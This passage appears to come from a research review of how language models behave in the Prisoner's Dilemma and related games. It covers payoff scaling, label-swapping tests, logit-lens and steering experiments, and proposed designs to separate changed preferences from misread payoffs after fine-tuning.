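At scale 1, if the other player scores 4 more points per round, a simulated player has a 60% chance of copying its strategy. At scale 0.1, the difference is 0.4 points and the chance is 51%, so players copy one another almost at random. At scale 10, the difference is 40 points and the chance is 98%. Larger payoffs therefore make the simulated players copy success more reliably, which in this game favors always defecting.

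In the first version, Huynh and colleagues attributed the gap between the two results to alignment training, which rewards models for helpful and considerate answers, and to human habits in the text that models learn from. Both could make a language model cooperate more than the evolutionary model predicts, but neither explains why cooperation should increase as the payoffs grow, because what a player gives up by cooperating grows at the same rate as what the partner gains.

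The experiments couldn't test either cause properly, because they didn't compare copies of one model before and after alignment training, and no people played the same games. A replication with three small open models also produced a result that fits poorly with the alignment explanation. Cooperation rose as the scale increased from its lowest values, but it stopped rising and sometimes fell at scales of 100 and 1,000, even though defection did the most harm there.

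Another possible explanation is that a model chooses almost at random when the payoffs differ by fractions of a point and more consistently when they differ by several points. Larger payoffs would then make a selfish model defect more and a generous one cooperate more, which could explain why payoff scale had opposite effects on different models. This would not explain why one model's cooperation rose and then fell.

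The way the numbers are written may also affect the model's choices. At scale 0.1, the penalties are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the model has to compare decimals. The zero also stays the same at every scale, while the other three penalties grow as the scale increases. In the revised version, Huynh and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between the possible explanations.

### Harsher and milder penalties

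Changing only some of the payoffs is different from rescaling them all. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, introduced the software that Huynh and colleagues later used, along with three versions of the Dilemma. In every version, a lone defector receives no penalty and a lone cooperator receives 10. The penalties for matching choices vary:

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cost of cooperating with a cooperator | Cost of cooperating with a defector | Saving if both cooperate instead of defecting |
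|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The names are slightly misleading because the mild version punishes mutual defection more than the conventional one does. It is mild in the sense that the players gain more by cooperating.

Defecting is dominant in all three versions, so a self-interested player in a single round has no reason to choose differently between them. A player with other preferences may have a good reason to. For example, Lu and colleagues' *homo moralis* gives some weight to what would happen if both players acted alike. If that weight is one half and the player expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting in the mild version and 1 point more in the conventional one, but 1 point less in the harsh one, so this player should defect only in the harsh version.

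Repeated play gives players another reason to choose differently in the harsh version. If two players take turns defecting in that version, they receive an average penalty of 5, the same as if they always cooperated. In the other two versions, taking turns is worse than cooperating. Because the incentives differ, a different cooperation rate under harsh penalties is not evidence of a framing effect.

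### The language of the prompt

Buscemi and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large play in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Software translated each prompt, and a native speaker corrected the translation. Outcomes varied with the language as well as the model, although language was not part of the rules.

The first version of Huynh and colleagues' study found similar differences between languages. Among the three small open models, "always defect" accounted for 34% of strategy labels in Arabic, 18% in Chinese and 10% in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues suggested that each language might carry cultural associations from the training data.

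In the supplement to the revised version, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward, which is a problem for this comparison. A model that took this literally and looked for the larger numbers would choose the action that the researchers count as cooperation, which carries a penalty of 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. Huynh and colleagues kept the FAIRGAME prompts unchanged to match the earlier protocol, so the fault probably affects both studies.

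The faulty sentence can't by itself explain the high rate of defection in Arabic, because a literal reading would have made the models look more cooperative, and the Chinese prompt had the same fault but a lower rate of defection. Still, the fault means that the prompts differed in more than their language. Huynh and colleagues now treat them as five different prompts and don't attribute differences in cooperation to language alone. Their comparisons of payoff scales within one language are more reliable, because the wording of the goal stays the same.

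### Stating payoffs and enlarging them

Stating payoffs made models cooperate less on average in Cobben and colleagues' stories, while enlarging payoffs made models cooperate more in Huynh and colleagues' first version. Both results can be true because the studies tested different changes. Cobben and colleagues compared stories with and without numbers, keeping payoffs between −10 and 10, whereas Huynh and colleagues always stated the numbers and varied their size. A model could therefore defect more when it sees payoffs, but less as those payoffs get larger.

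Qwen3 8B was tested in both studies and showed both effects, so differences between the models tested cannot fully explain why the results conflict. Adding numbers to the stories lowered its total-payoff success by at least 15 points. In the repeated Dilemma, its cooperation rose from about a quarter to about two thirds as the scale increased, then fell somewhat. GPT-4o was also tested in both studies, but adding numbers to the stories barely affected it, so its results do not conflict.

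The length of the game may matter more. Cobben and colleagues' players meet only once, so they can't retaliate as players in the repeated Dilemma can. Their stories also include bystanders, who are absent from the repeated games. Neither study changed one of these features on its own, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributes. In the revised results, larger payoffs no longer raise cooperation in every model, so the two studies also disagree less.

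Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same one-shot Dilemma, first without numbers and then with the payoffs at several scales. Repeating the experiment with the Delight would help test the explanation based on noisy choices. If larger payoffs only make choices more consistent, both selfish and generous models should cooperate more in the Delight as the payoffs grow, even if their cooperation rates change in opposite directions in the Dilemma.

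## Familiar games and the words Cooperate and Defect

A model that ignores the payoffs will pass any test that only rescales them. A harder test keeps the words "cooperate" and "defect" but swaps their payoffs. A model that chooses by the payoffs should then switch its answers too. If researchers instead keep the payoffs and replace the words, that model should choose the same move under its new name.

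### A Dilemma with its payoffs reversed

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of prison. The model played as A, and fewer years were better. A flipped version exchanged the consequences of the two words:

| Choices | Standard version | Flipped version |
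|---|---|---|
| Both "cooperate" | 1 year each | 3 years each |
| A "cooperates", B "defects" | A 5 years, B 0 | A 0 years, B 5 |
| A "defects", B "cooperates" | A 0 years, B 5 | A 5 years, B 0 |
| Both "defect" | 3 years each | 1 year each |

In the flipped version, choosing "cooperate" saves A two years if B "cooperates" and one year if B "defects". "Cooperate" is therefore the dominant action in a single round, even though both players do better if both "defect". The flipped version is thus an ordinary Dilemma with its labels swapped, not a Delight.

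Here, a rise in "defection" means the model is more often choosing the action that benefits both players, which is the opposite of its usual meaning. That can be a sensible way to open a repeated game, especially since the prompt doesn't say when the game ends. A selfish player thinking only about the current round should also switch words between the two versions, but from "defect" to "cooperate", so a model that gives the same word in both is responding to the word.

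Ong ran each condition 20 times and recorded only the first move. He worded the prompt in three ways. One named the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, another dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the action words, and the last described a competition over dollars with choices X and Y. The table shows how often each model chose "defect" (or Y), first with the standard payoffs and then, after the arrow, with the flipped ones.

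| Wording | Model | With a reasoning step | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | GPT-4o | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Game named | Mistral-Nemo | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Name removed | GPT-4o | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% |
| Name removed | Mistral-Nemo | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| X and Y | GPT-4o | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% |
| X and Y | Mistral-Nemo | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, flipping the payoffs did not change the models' choices. In the published explanations, both models recommended tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation, and they applied the term "cooperation" to the action with that label rather than to the one that now benefited both players.

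Even when the game wasn't named, GPT-4o recognized the Prisoner's Dilemma from its description. In one explanation, it copied the new prison terms for matching choices correctly but wrote that a lone defector goes free, as in the standard version. Ong blames this mistake for GPT-4o's "cooperate" answers, but the mistake gave the model even more reason to defect. With those numbers, defecting would have saved it three years in prison against a cooperator and four against a defector. A remembered rule about how to open the game explains the answers better.

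Ong also suggests that reasoning may make a model rely more on such assumptions, since GPT-4o switched in 7 of 20 runs with a reasoning step and 14 of 20 without one. By a recalculation, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if the reasoning step made no difference. With X and Y, GPT-4o switched more often when it reasoned, doing so in all 20 runs. Reasoning may help when the model works from the payoffs in the prompt and hurt when the wording leads it to reason about a famous game instead.

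The X and Y prompt also replaced prison with money, so the action words may not explain the whole change. In the flipped game, GPT-4o described Y as cooperation. This was correct because Y was the action that benefited both players, though Ong sees a remaining assumption in the description.

Tennant and colleagues' models also kept choosing a familiar label after its meaning changed, but their training had just rewarded them for choosing it. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo showed a similar tendency without special training on the game. A model with this tendency would play the Delight perfectly if the prompt called the better action "cooperate", but badly if it called that action "defect".

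### Neutral letters

Akata and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by labelling the actions F and J. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. To check that the labels weren't responsible, they also tried the pairs X and Q, and R and H, and expressed payoffs in points, dollars or coins. The chance of joint cooperation was at most 10% in all but two combinations, both of which used coins.

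This result is compatible with Ong's because replacing one meaningless letter with another, unlike replacing "cooperate" with X, removes no information about the game. GPT-4's unforgiving play didn't depend on a particular pair of letters, but the test can't show how it would have played with the words "cooperate" and "defect".

Akata and colleagues also used neutral letters in an early test of five models on "win–win" games, in which one outcome is best for both players. These include games like the Delight. Each model's score is the points it earned as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored 0.99, Llama 2 0.92 and Claude 2 0.88, and all five models scored higher than they did in games like the Dilemma. But the scores don't show how often a model rejected a dominant action, because the win–win family also includes games with more than one equilibrium, like the Stag Hunt.

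### Removing the cues one at a time

Ong's prompts changed several things at once. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the cues in smaller steps in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They used four open models with 8 to 72 billion weights (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B). Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

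Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a basic prompt that named the Prisoner's Dilemma and included a hint that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. It also told each player to be rational and maximise its own total payoff. When the models were asked for a one-word answer, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about one round out of 50.

They then removed the hint, removed the name, rescaled the payoffs, and finally renamed the actions Circle and Square. The rescaling doubled each payoff and added 1, giving 11, 7, 3 and 1. This does not change which action is better. The table shows the first player's average cooperation rate at a temperature of 0.7.

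| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating without the hint or the game's name, and their cooperation rates fell sharply only when the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, almost always defected in the named game. It cooperated about half the time when the name was removed, and then in every round when the payoffs changed scale, so its defection in the named game did not come from comparing the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that Llama-3-8B was responding to the named game, much as GPT-4o did in Ong's experiment,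 although GPT-4o responded by cooperating.

The exact rates with Circle and Square matter less than the fall itself, because they come from three to five sampled runs per model and varied widely between runs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made the models always give their most likely answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the disguised game and Qwen2.5-32B in only 8%.

The larger models' cooperation also may not have been a failure, although Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a complete failure to play the Nash equilibrium. Their prompt asked for the highest total over many rounds and did not state when the game would end. Over 50 rounds, two constant cooperators earn 150 points each, while two constant defectors earn 50 each. A rational player could cooperate for that reason, but the same is true when the actions are called Circle and Square, so it doesn't explain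 why the new labels made the models cooperate less.

The larger models didn't choose "Cooperate" regardless of their partner, either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured the distance between each pair's play and the nearest equilibrium. In the Dilemma, if the two players cooperate at rates a and b, this distance is

√(2(a² + b²))

The distance is 0 when both models always defect and 2 when both always cooperate, and the average of their cooperation rates can be at most half the distance. When a larger model played Llama-3-8B, the distance was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the pair's average cooperation rate was below 5%. The larger models stopped cooperating with a partner that kept defecting.

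### Forty-eight random games

One disguised Dilemma could be unusual, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and used Circle and Square as labels in all of them. Six were social dilemmas, in which both players have a dominant action but would do better if neither took it. The first player's cooperation rates in these six games were:

| Random dilemma | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
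|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 39% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 31% | 35% | 11% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 1% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that no model always cooperated in any of these games, though Llama-3-8B came close in one. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-72B, which cooperated in every round of the named Dilemma but almost never in these games. This suggests that it could find a dominant action from the numbers. However, a recalculation from the distances implies that the copy of the model playing the other side still cooperated in about 30% of rounds in two of the games.

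This comparison changes the payoffs as well as the words. Each random dilemma has its own payoffs, which differ between the two players, and this may partly explain a lower cooperation rate. Comparing the earlier prompts that use familiar words with those that use shapes is a better test of the labels' effect. The random games show that the result doesn't depend on one payoff table.

Even with neutral labels, the models did not reliably play equilibria, so their habit of choosing "Cooperate" does not fully explain their poor play. Across all 48 games, play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

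Three of the random games resemble the Delight, because each player has a dominant action and both get their best possible outcome when they play it. In one of them, the dominant action earns the first player 5 or 7 extra points and the second player 5 or 6, depending on the other player's action. This game should be easy, but Llama-3-70B's average distance from equilibrium was 0.68, which means its two copies chose the worse action in 24% to 34% of their moves on average. The other three models chose the worse action in at most 7% of their moves in any of the three games.

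In that game, unlike in the Delight, the worse action also reduces a player's lead over its partner, so selfish, generous and competitive players would all avoid it. Llama-3-70B's choices are therefore a clear example of "defection" that lowers the player's own payoff and probably came from misreading or noise, in a model with ten times as many weights as Lore and colleagues' student model.

### Asking for reasoning first

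Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also let the models reason before answering in the named Dilemma. In one version, they told the models to think step by step. In another, they told the models that they could reason privately, without the opponent seeing it. The table gives the highest average cooperation rate consistent with the reported distances.

| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
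|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one word | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Think step by step | 2% | 0% | 22% | 15% |
| Reason privately | 22% | 47% | 42% | 67% |

Llama-3-70B stopped cooperating when it thought step by step, and the two Qwen models cooperated much less. Li and Shirado found similar drops when models reasoned in single-round games. Private reasoning had a smaller and much less consistent effect on the larger models. The private instruction permitted reasoning but did not require it, so a model could skip it. The promise of secrecy may also have mattered.

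The fall in cooperation doesn't prove that the models worked out the dominant action themselves, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos left the equilibrium hint in the step-by-step prompt. The hint had little effect on one-word answers, but a model that writes several sentences has more opportunity to repeat the hint and follow it.

### Reading the choice inside a model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then looked for the source of these choices inside Llama-3-8B. The model passes a prompt through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts this list into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to estimate which token would score highest if the model stopped there.

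They compared the scores of only the two action words. If z(C) is the score for "Cooperate" and z(D) the score for "Defect", the share for "Cooperate" is

e^z(C) / (e^z(C) + e^z(D))

If the logit for "Cooperate" is 3 higher than the logit for "Defect", "Cooperate" has 95% of the two words' combined probability. That combined probability can still be small, because this percentage excludes every other word the model might produce next.

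The test prompts contained invented histories in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. "Defect" had the larger share up to layer 23. The share for "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 before falling to 0.39 at the last layer, which left Llama-3-8B favouring defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the rise a cooperative override and the fall a correction. Readings from intermediate layers are only estimates, though, because the model answers only after the remaining layers have finished processing.

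They checked whether a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text, produced the rise. Switching off the five heads that paid most attention to the opponent's earlier moves shifted the final share by only 0.04. Switching off all 32 heads in layer 10 shifted it by 0.22, which confirmed the method could detect an effect. The signal doesn't seem to depend on those five heads, but the experiment covered few others.

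Two larger models showed a similar late rise:

| Model | Highest late share for "Cooperate" | Final share | Cooperation in one-word answers | Cooperation when thinking step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2% | At most 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 100% | At most 15% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the models rank in the same order by final shares as by step-by-step cooperation, but this claim depends on an error. They describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale it means constant mutual defection. The model with the most cooperative internal reading cooperated least after reasoning.

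The final shares fit the one-word answers better, since the two models above one half cooperated and the one below defected. This may be because the lens measures the share before the model has written any reasoning. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the measurements are sensitive to the prompt. In an earlier version of the study, which used different prompts, Llama-3-70B's final share was 0.45, below one half instead of above it.

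The late rise depended on the action words. It appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used "Cooperate" and "Defect", with peaks between 0.93 and 0.95. With Circle and Square, the share for the cooperative action peaked at layer 8 and declined to 0.15 at the end. The late rise was also absent from six of the random games. In those games, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt, and the final reading was higher for the action the players had been repeating.

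However, the internal signal doesn't explain how Llama-3-8B's behaviour changed as the other cues were removed, including why it started cooperating when the game lost its name. The model's final share stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 in all four versions with the familiar words, while its actual cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%. The internal tests used invented histories and left out the chat formatting from the actual games, which may explain some of the difference.

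### Steering the choice

A correlation between an internal signal and an answer doesn't show that the signal affects the answer. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the model's internal numbers while it processes a prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated an average difference between the model's internal states on contrasting prompts at layer 22, scaled it to length 1, and used this direction, v, in two ways:

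- Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream h at three layers and every position in the text: h + αv.
- Setting the amount of v to a fixed value c at layer 22 and the last position only: h + (c − h·v)v. They call this clamping.

Without steering, the share for "Cooperate" was 0.39. Adding v with α at −5 lowered it to 0.005, while values of 5, 10 and 15 raised it to 0.51, 0.82 and 0.97. The model's text was visibly worse by α = 10 and collapsed into repetition by 20. Clamping raised the share steadily from 0.00 to 0.93 as c went from −30 to 30, and the text remained fluent.

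These figures measure a preference between two words and do not show that the model made a different move. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the unsteered model continue the test prompts, it began "Please respond with your answer" and did not choose an action. With the strongest clamp towards cooperation, it began "Please make a decision". They did not have steered models play a game, so the effect of steering on cooperation rates is unknown.

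They also checked whether v was special. They repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and got three directions that nearly matched one another but had almost nothing in common with v. They then compared all of these with three random directions:

| Direction | Share for "Cooperate", c = −30 | Share for "Cooperate", c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original v | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| New extraction A | 0.05 | 0.08 |
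| New extraction B | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| New extraction C | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Random 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Random 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Random 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that v is privileged, because clamping it works much better than clamping the new extractions. This is less convincing given that two of the three random directions also moved the share well above and well below its starting point of 0.39. Their effects were reversed, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Clamping v gave the widest range, though three random directions are too few to tell how unusual that is.

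The direction v does not represent cooperation in general either. In the Stag Hunt, adding more of it pushed Llama-3-8B towards hunting the hare, which abandons the partner. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that v therefore does more than encode the word "Defect". But v is hard to interpret as a preference for helping, because it favours cooperating in one game and abandoning the partner in another. It also gave no reliable control in the Battle of the Sexes or Matching Pennies.

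### Steering generosity

Other researchers have steered models with directions that don't come from the Dilemma. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) studied the Dictator Game using directions that represented demographic traits of the character the model was playing. Adding these directions changed how much the model gave.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a co-worker, and told it to answer either selflessly or selfishly. The direction is the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of answer. Because the answers were about charity and favours, the direction is less likely to depend on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

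Adding this direction raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100. It also made the model cooperate more often in a one-shot Dilemma. Subtracting it had a weaker effect, and strong subtraction increased the amounts offered in two games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one internal scale.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results, subtracting 5 units of v almost eliminated the share for "Cooperate", while adding 5 units raised it by only 0.12. This doesn't support their alternative explanation that adding a cooperative direction amplifies an active process while subtracting it can only suppress one.

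*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also casts doubt on a general rule that subtraction works poorly. Adding a direction taken from the Dictator Game raised a model's average investment in the Trust Game from 16.4% of the available money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The same direction also shifted contributions in a public goods game, so at least some steering effects carry over to games with different rules.

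A steered model can sound more generous without acting much more generously. In Sun and Zhang's Apology Game, the model decided how much to pay another player after earlier costing them $100. At the strongest steering setting, another model's rating of the steered model's altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%. Steering along a separate direction for forgiveness made some choices less forgiving. In the Trust Game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but cautiously sent only about $30.

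Sun and Zhang also found partly separate directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others. This distinction matters for the Dilemma, where a model's cooperation may reflect its own altruism or an expectation that its partner will cooperate too. However, Sun and Zhang tested only one model and used another language model to rate the answers and extract the choices from them.

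### A possible link with fine-tuning

None of these steering studies compared a model before and after training on games, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did compare Llama-3-8B with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to follow instructions. In the base model, the share for "Cooperate" reached about 0.99 and stayed high to the end. The late fall towards "Defect" appeared only in the instruction-tuned model.

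For this model at least, the cooperative signal did not come from training to be a helpful assistant, one of the explanations Huynh and colleagues proposed for cooperation in language models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest it came from the largely cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this. They examined the base model only with the logit lens, using prompts from their earlier, less controlled procedure, and did not have it play the games.

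The comparison suggests how fine-tuning might increase defection without giving a model a new goal. Training could leave most of the internal processing unchanged and alter only how strongly the final layers favour one answer. This hypothesis could explain why Lore and colleagues' student came to defect at nearly the same rate in all four games, including the Delight.

One reason for caution is that the two studies used different labels. Lore and colleagues called the actions "C" and "D", while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the late rise with the full words "Cooperate" and "Defect" but not with "Circle" and "Square". The letters could have the same effect as the words, since writing on game theory often uses them as abbreviations, or they could work like any other pair of letters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not test the letters, nor did they test LLaMa2-7b, the student's original model.

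## Telling a changed preference from a misread game

To find out why a model defects more after training, researchers can ask it about the game directly. They can also add games in which a changed preference, a misreading and a general lean towards one answer would lead to different choices.

### Comprehension checks

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play Dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. While preparing the prompt, they replaced the request for a move with questions about the game:

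| Topic | What the questions asked |
|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest and highest payoffs in a round, the allowed actions, and a player's payoff for a given pair of actions |
| Time | The current round, and what a player did and earned in a given earlier round |
| State | How often a player had chosen each action, and the player's total points |

Fontana and colleagues asked these questions in every round of three games against a random opponent. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on most questions. With an earlier prompt that left out the running totals, Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and adding up points. Adding the totals to the prompt made its answers nearly perfect. Telling the model to think step by step did not help.

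The amount of history in the prompt also affected Llama 2's choices. Against an opponent that always defected, it began defecting within about ten rounds. With the full history in the prompt, it then drifted back to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50, but with only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Someone who saw only the full-history games might call Llama 2 forgiving, but the long prompt was probably part of the cause.

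Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round history because it produced the defection they expected. That is reasonable when the opponent always defects, but choosing a prompt this way in a study of whether a model prefers to defect would assume the answer.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) asked four newer models the same questions. Three always gave the right payoff for a pair of actions, and the fourth, a Llama model, did so 82% of the time. Finding a dominant action requires four payoffs, and if the Llama model's errors were independent, it would get all four right only 45% of the time.

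These questions also test only whether a model can look up a payoff. GPT-3.5 did this correctly in the Delight but then compared two payoffs wrongly. A better check would also ask which action earns more if the other player chooses D, and what the other player would earn. For stories without numbers, Chan and colleagues asked writers to explain why both players preferred mutual cooperation to mutual defection, why each would still rather defect, and how one player's defection hurt the other. Researchers could ask the model the same questions.

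*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured both comprehension and choice in a Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a share of a resource and end the game or let it continue. The models also took the comprehension test from the original human experiment. Most scored above 97%, and the analysis included those that scored lower. A study of preferences should report its results both with and without the lower-scoring models.

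A model can also understand a game without acting on what it knows. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model could have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three by choosing the best reply to its own stated beliefs about its opponent. Conversely, a model can choose well despite misreading its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model identified a random opponent correctly only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time, because defecting was a good choice even without knowing who the opponent was.

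*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates knowing what to do from doing it, using a task that gives the model the exact probability with which to choose each action. Similarly, in the Delight, a researcher could tell the model that C earns more whatever the other player does, then ask for the action that earns more. If the model still answered D, the cause would be something other than misreading the payoffs.

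### What each explanation predicts

Greater self-interest, rivalry and a general lean towards D all lower cooperation in the Dilemma. In the Delight, rivalry and a lean towards D still lower cooperation, but self-interest does not. Researchers could separate rivalry from a lean towards D by adding two variants of the Delight.

The first variant swaps S and T, so a lone cooperator earns 5 points and a lone defector earns 3. Cooperating then improves a player's lead as well as its score, so even a rival should cooperate. The second variant keeps the model's own payoffs but gives its partner 5 points in every outcome. A rival can then increase its lead only by earning more itself, so it should cooperate too. A model that has learned to compare only its own T and S would still defect.

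| What training changed | Dilemma | Delight | Delight with S and T swapped | Delight with partner fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More self-interest | Falls | Does not fall | Does not fall | Does not fall |
| More rivalry | Falls | Falls | Does not fall | Does not fall |
| Comparing only T and S | Falls | Falls | Does not fall | Falls |
| General lean towards D | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
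| More random answers | Moves towards 50% | Moves towards 50% | Moves towards 50% | Moves towards 50% |

A cooperation rate near zero can't fall much, so these patterns are visible only if the untrained model cooperates often enough. If every rate starts above 50%, random answering and a lean towards the letter D both lower cooperation. Swapping the letters on the actions would distinguish them, because a lean towards D would then raise cooperation, while random answering would still lower it.

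The untrained model can show whether the test works. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, added one-sentence instructions to a repeated Dilemma. "Try to get more points than the other agent" made four of five models always defect, and "Maximize your own number of points" made three of them defect almost always. In the Delight, the untrained model should choose differently under the two instructions. If it doesn't, the test probably can't detect rivalry that comes from training either.

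*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a test close to the Delight, a ten-round Dilemma with the payoffs changed so that cooperating was dominant in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Self-interest doesn't explain these late defections, and a player consistently trying to outscore the other would have defected earlier. The model seems to have carried over a habit from the ordinary Dilemma, where players often defect at the end. Its average defection rate of about 3% would have hidden this pattern.

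### Fitting preferences and errors together

Researchers can also estimate these causes together instead of comparing a few games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted a model of both what an agent values and how its choices can go wrong, including through random lapses and short-sighted planning.

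A simpler version would suit one-shot games. Pal and colleagues used a family of Dilemmas with R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x. Cooperating costs a player x points and gives its partner 10, whatever the partner does. They varied x from 0 to 10. Values between −10 and 0 would turn the game into a Delight. If a player gives weight w to each of its partner's points, its gain from cooperating is 10w − x, and its chance of cooperating could be

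(1 − ε) / (1 + e^−(a + β(10w − x))) + ε/2

Each explanation has its own term in the formula. The share of random answers is ε, and β measures how closely the other answers follow the payoffs. A negative value of a means the player leans towards defection. The weight w is 0 for a self-interested player and −1 for a player who cares only about its lead over the other player. Fitting the formula to choices made before and after training would show which terms changed.

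If cooperating always gives the partner 10 points, a and w can't be told apart, because lowering either reduces cooperation in the same way at every x. To separate them, researchers would also have to vary the number of points the partner gets. When cooperating gives the partner nothing, w has no effect, so any remaining lean comes from a.

For this purpose, the formula used by Abels and colleagues would need to add a constant lean towards one action and allow a negative weight on the partner's points. It can already reward unequal payoffs, but this doesn't capture rivalry because it rewards being behind as much as being ahead.

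### The interaction to estimate

A study with only the Dilemma and the Delight can still compare how training changed each one:

interaction = (Delight after − Delight before) − (Dilemma after − Dilemma before)

Researchers should calculate this separately for each social setting, since an average could hide opposite changes. In this invented example, each rate comes from 300 runs:

| Setting | Dilemma | Delight | Interaction | 95% margin |
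|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-mates | 70% → 50% | 90% → 88% | +18 points | ±9 |
| Friends | 80% → 68% | 92% → 80% | 0 points | ±9 |
| Chief executives | 20% → 35% | 95% → 80% | −30 points | ±9 |

With team-mates, almost all of the drop in cooperation was in the Dilemma, as expected if the model had become more self-interested. But if the prompt asks for the highest score, a model that had only learned to read the payoffs would change in the same way, so comprehension scores from before and after training are also needed. With friends, cooperation fell equally in both games, which fits rivalry or a general tendency to choose D. With chief executives, both cooperation rates moved towards 50%, which suggests more random answers.

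Percentage points can mislead when the two games start at different rates. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of cooperating by 1 in both games. A rate of 90% falls to 77%, while a rate of 60% falls to 36%. The interaction is about +11 points, although the log-odds fell equally in both games. In log-odds, the team-mates result above is +0.64 with a margin of ±0.61, so it is still distinguishable from zero, but only just.

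Noise may not affect both games equally either. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models chose the action prescribed by game theory less often as games became more complex. Its measure of complexity includes conflict between the players' payoffs, which is present in the Dilemma but not in the Delight.

### How many runs are enough

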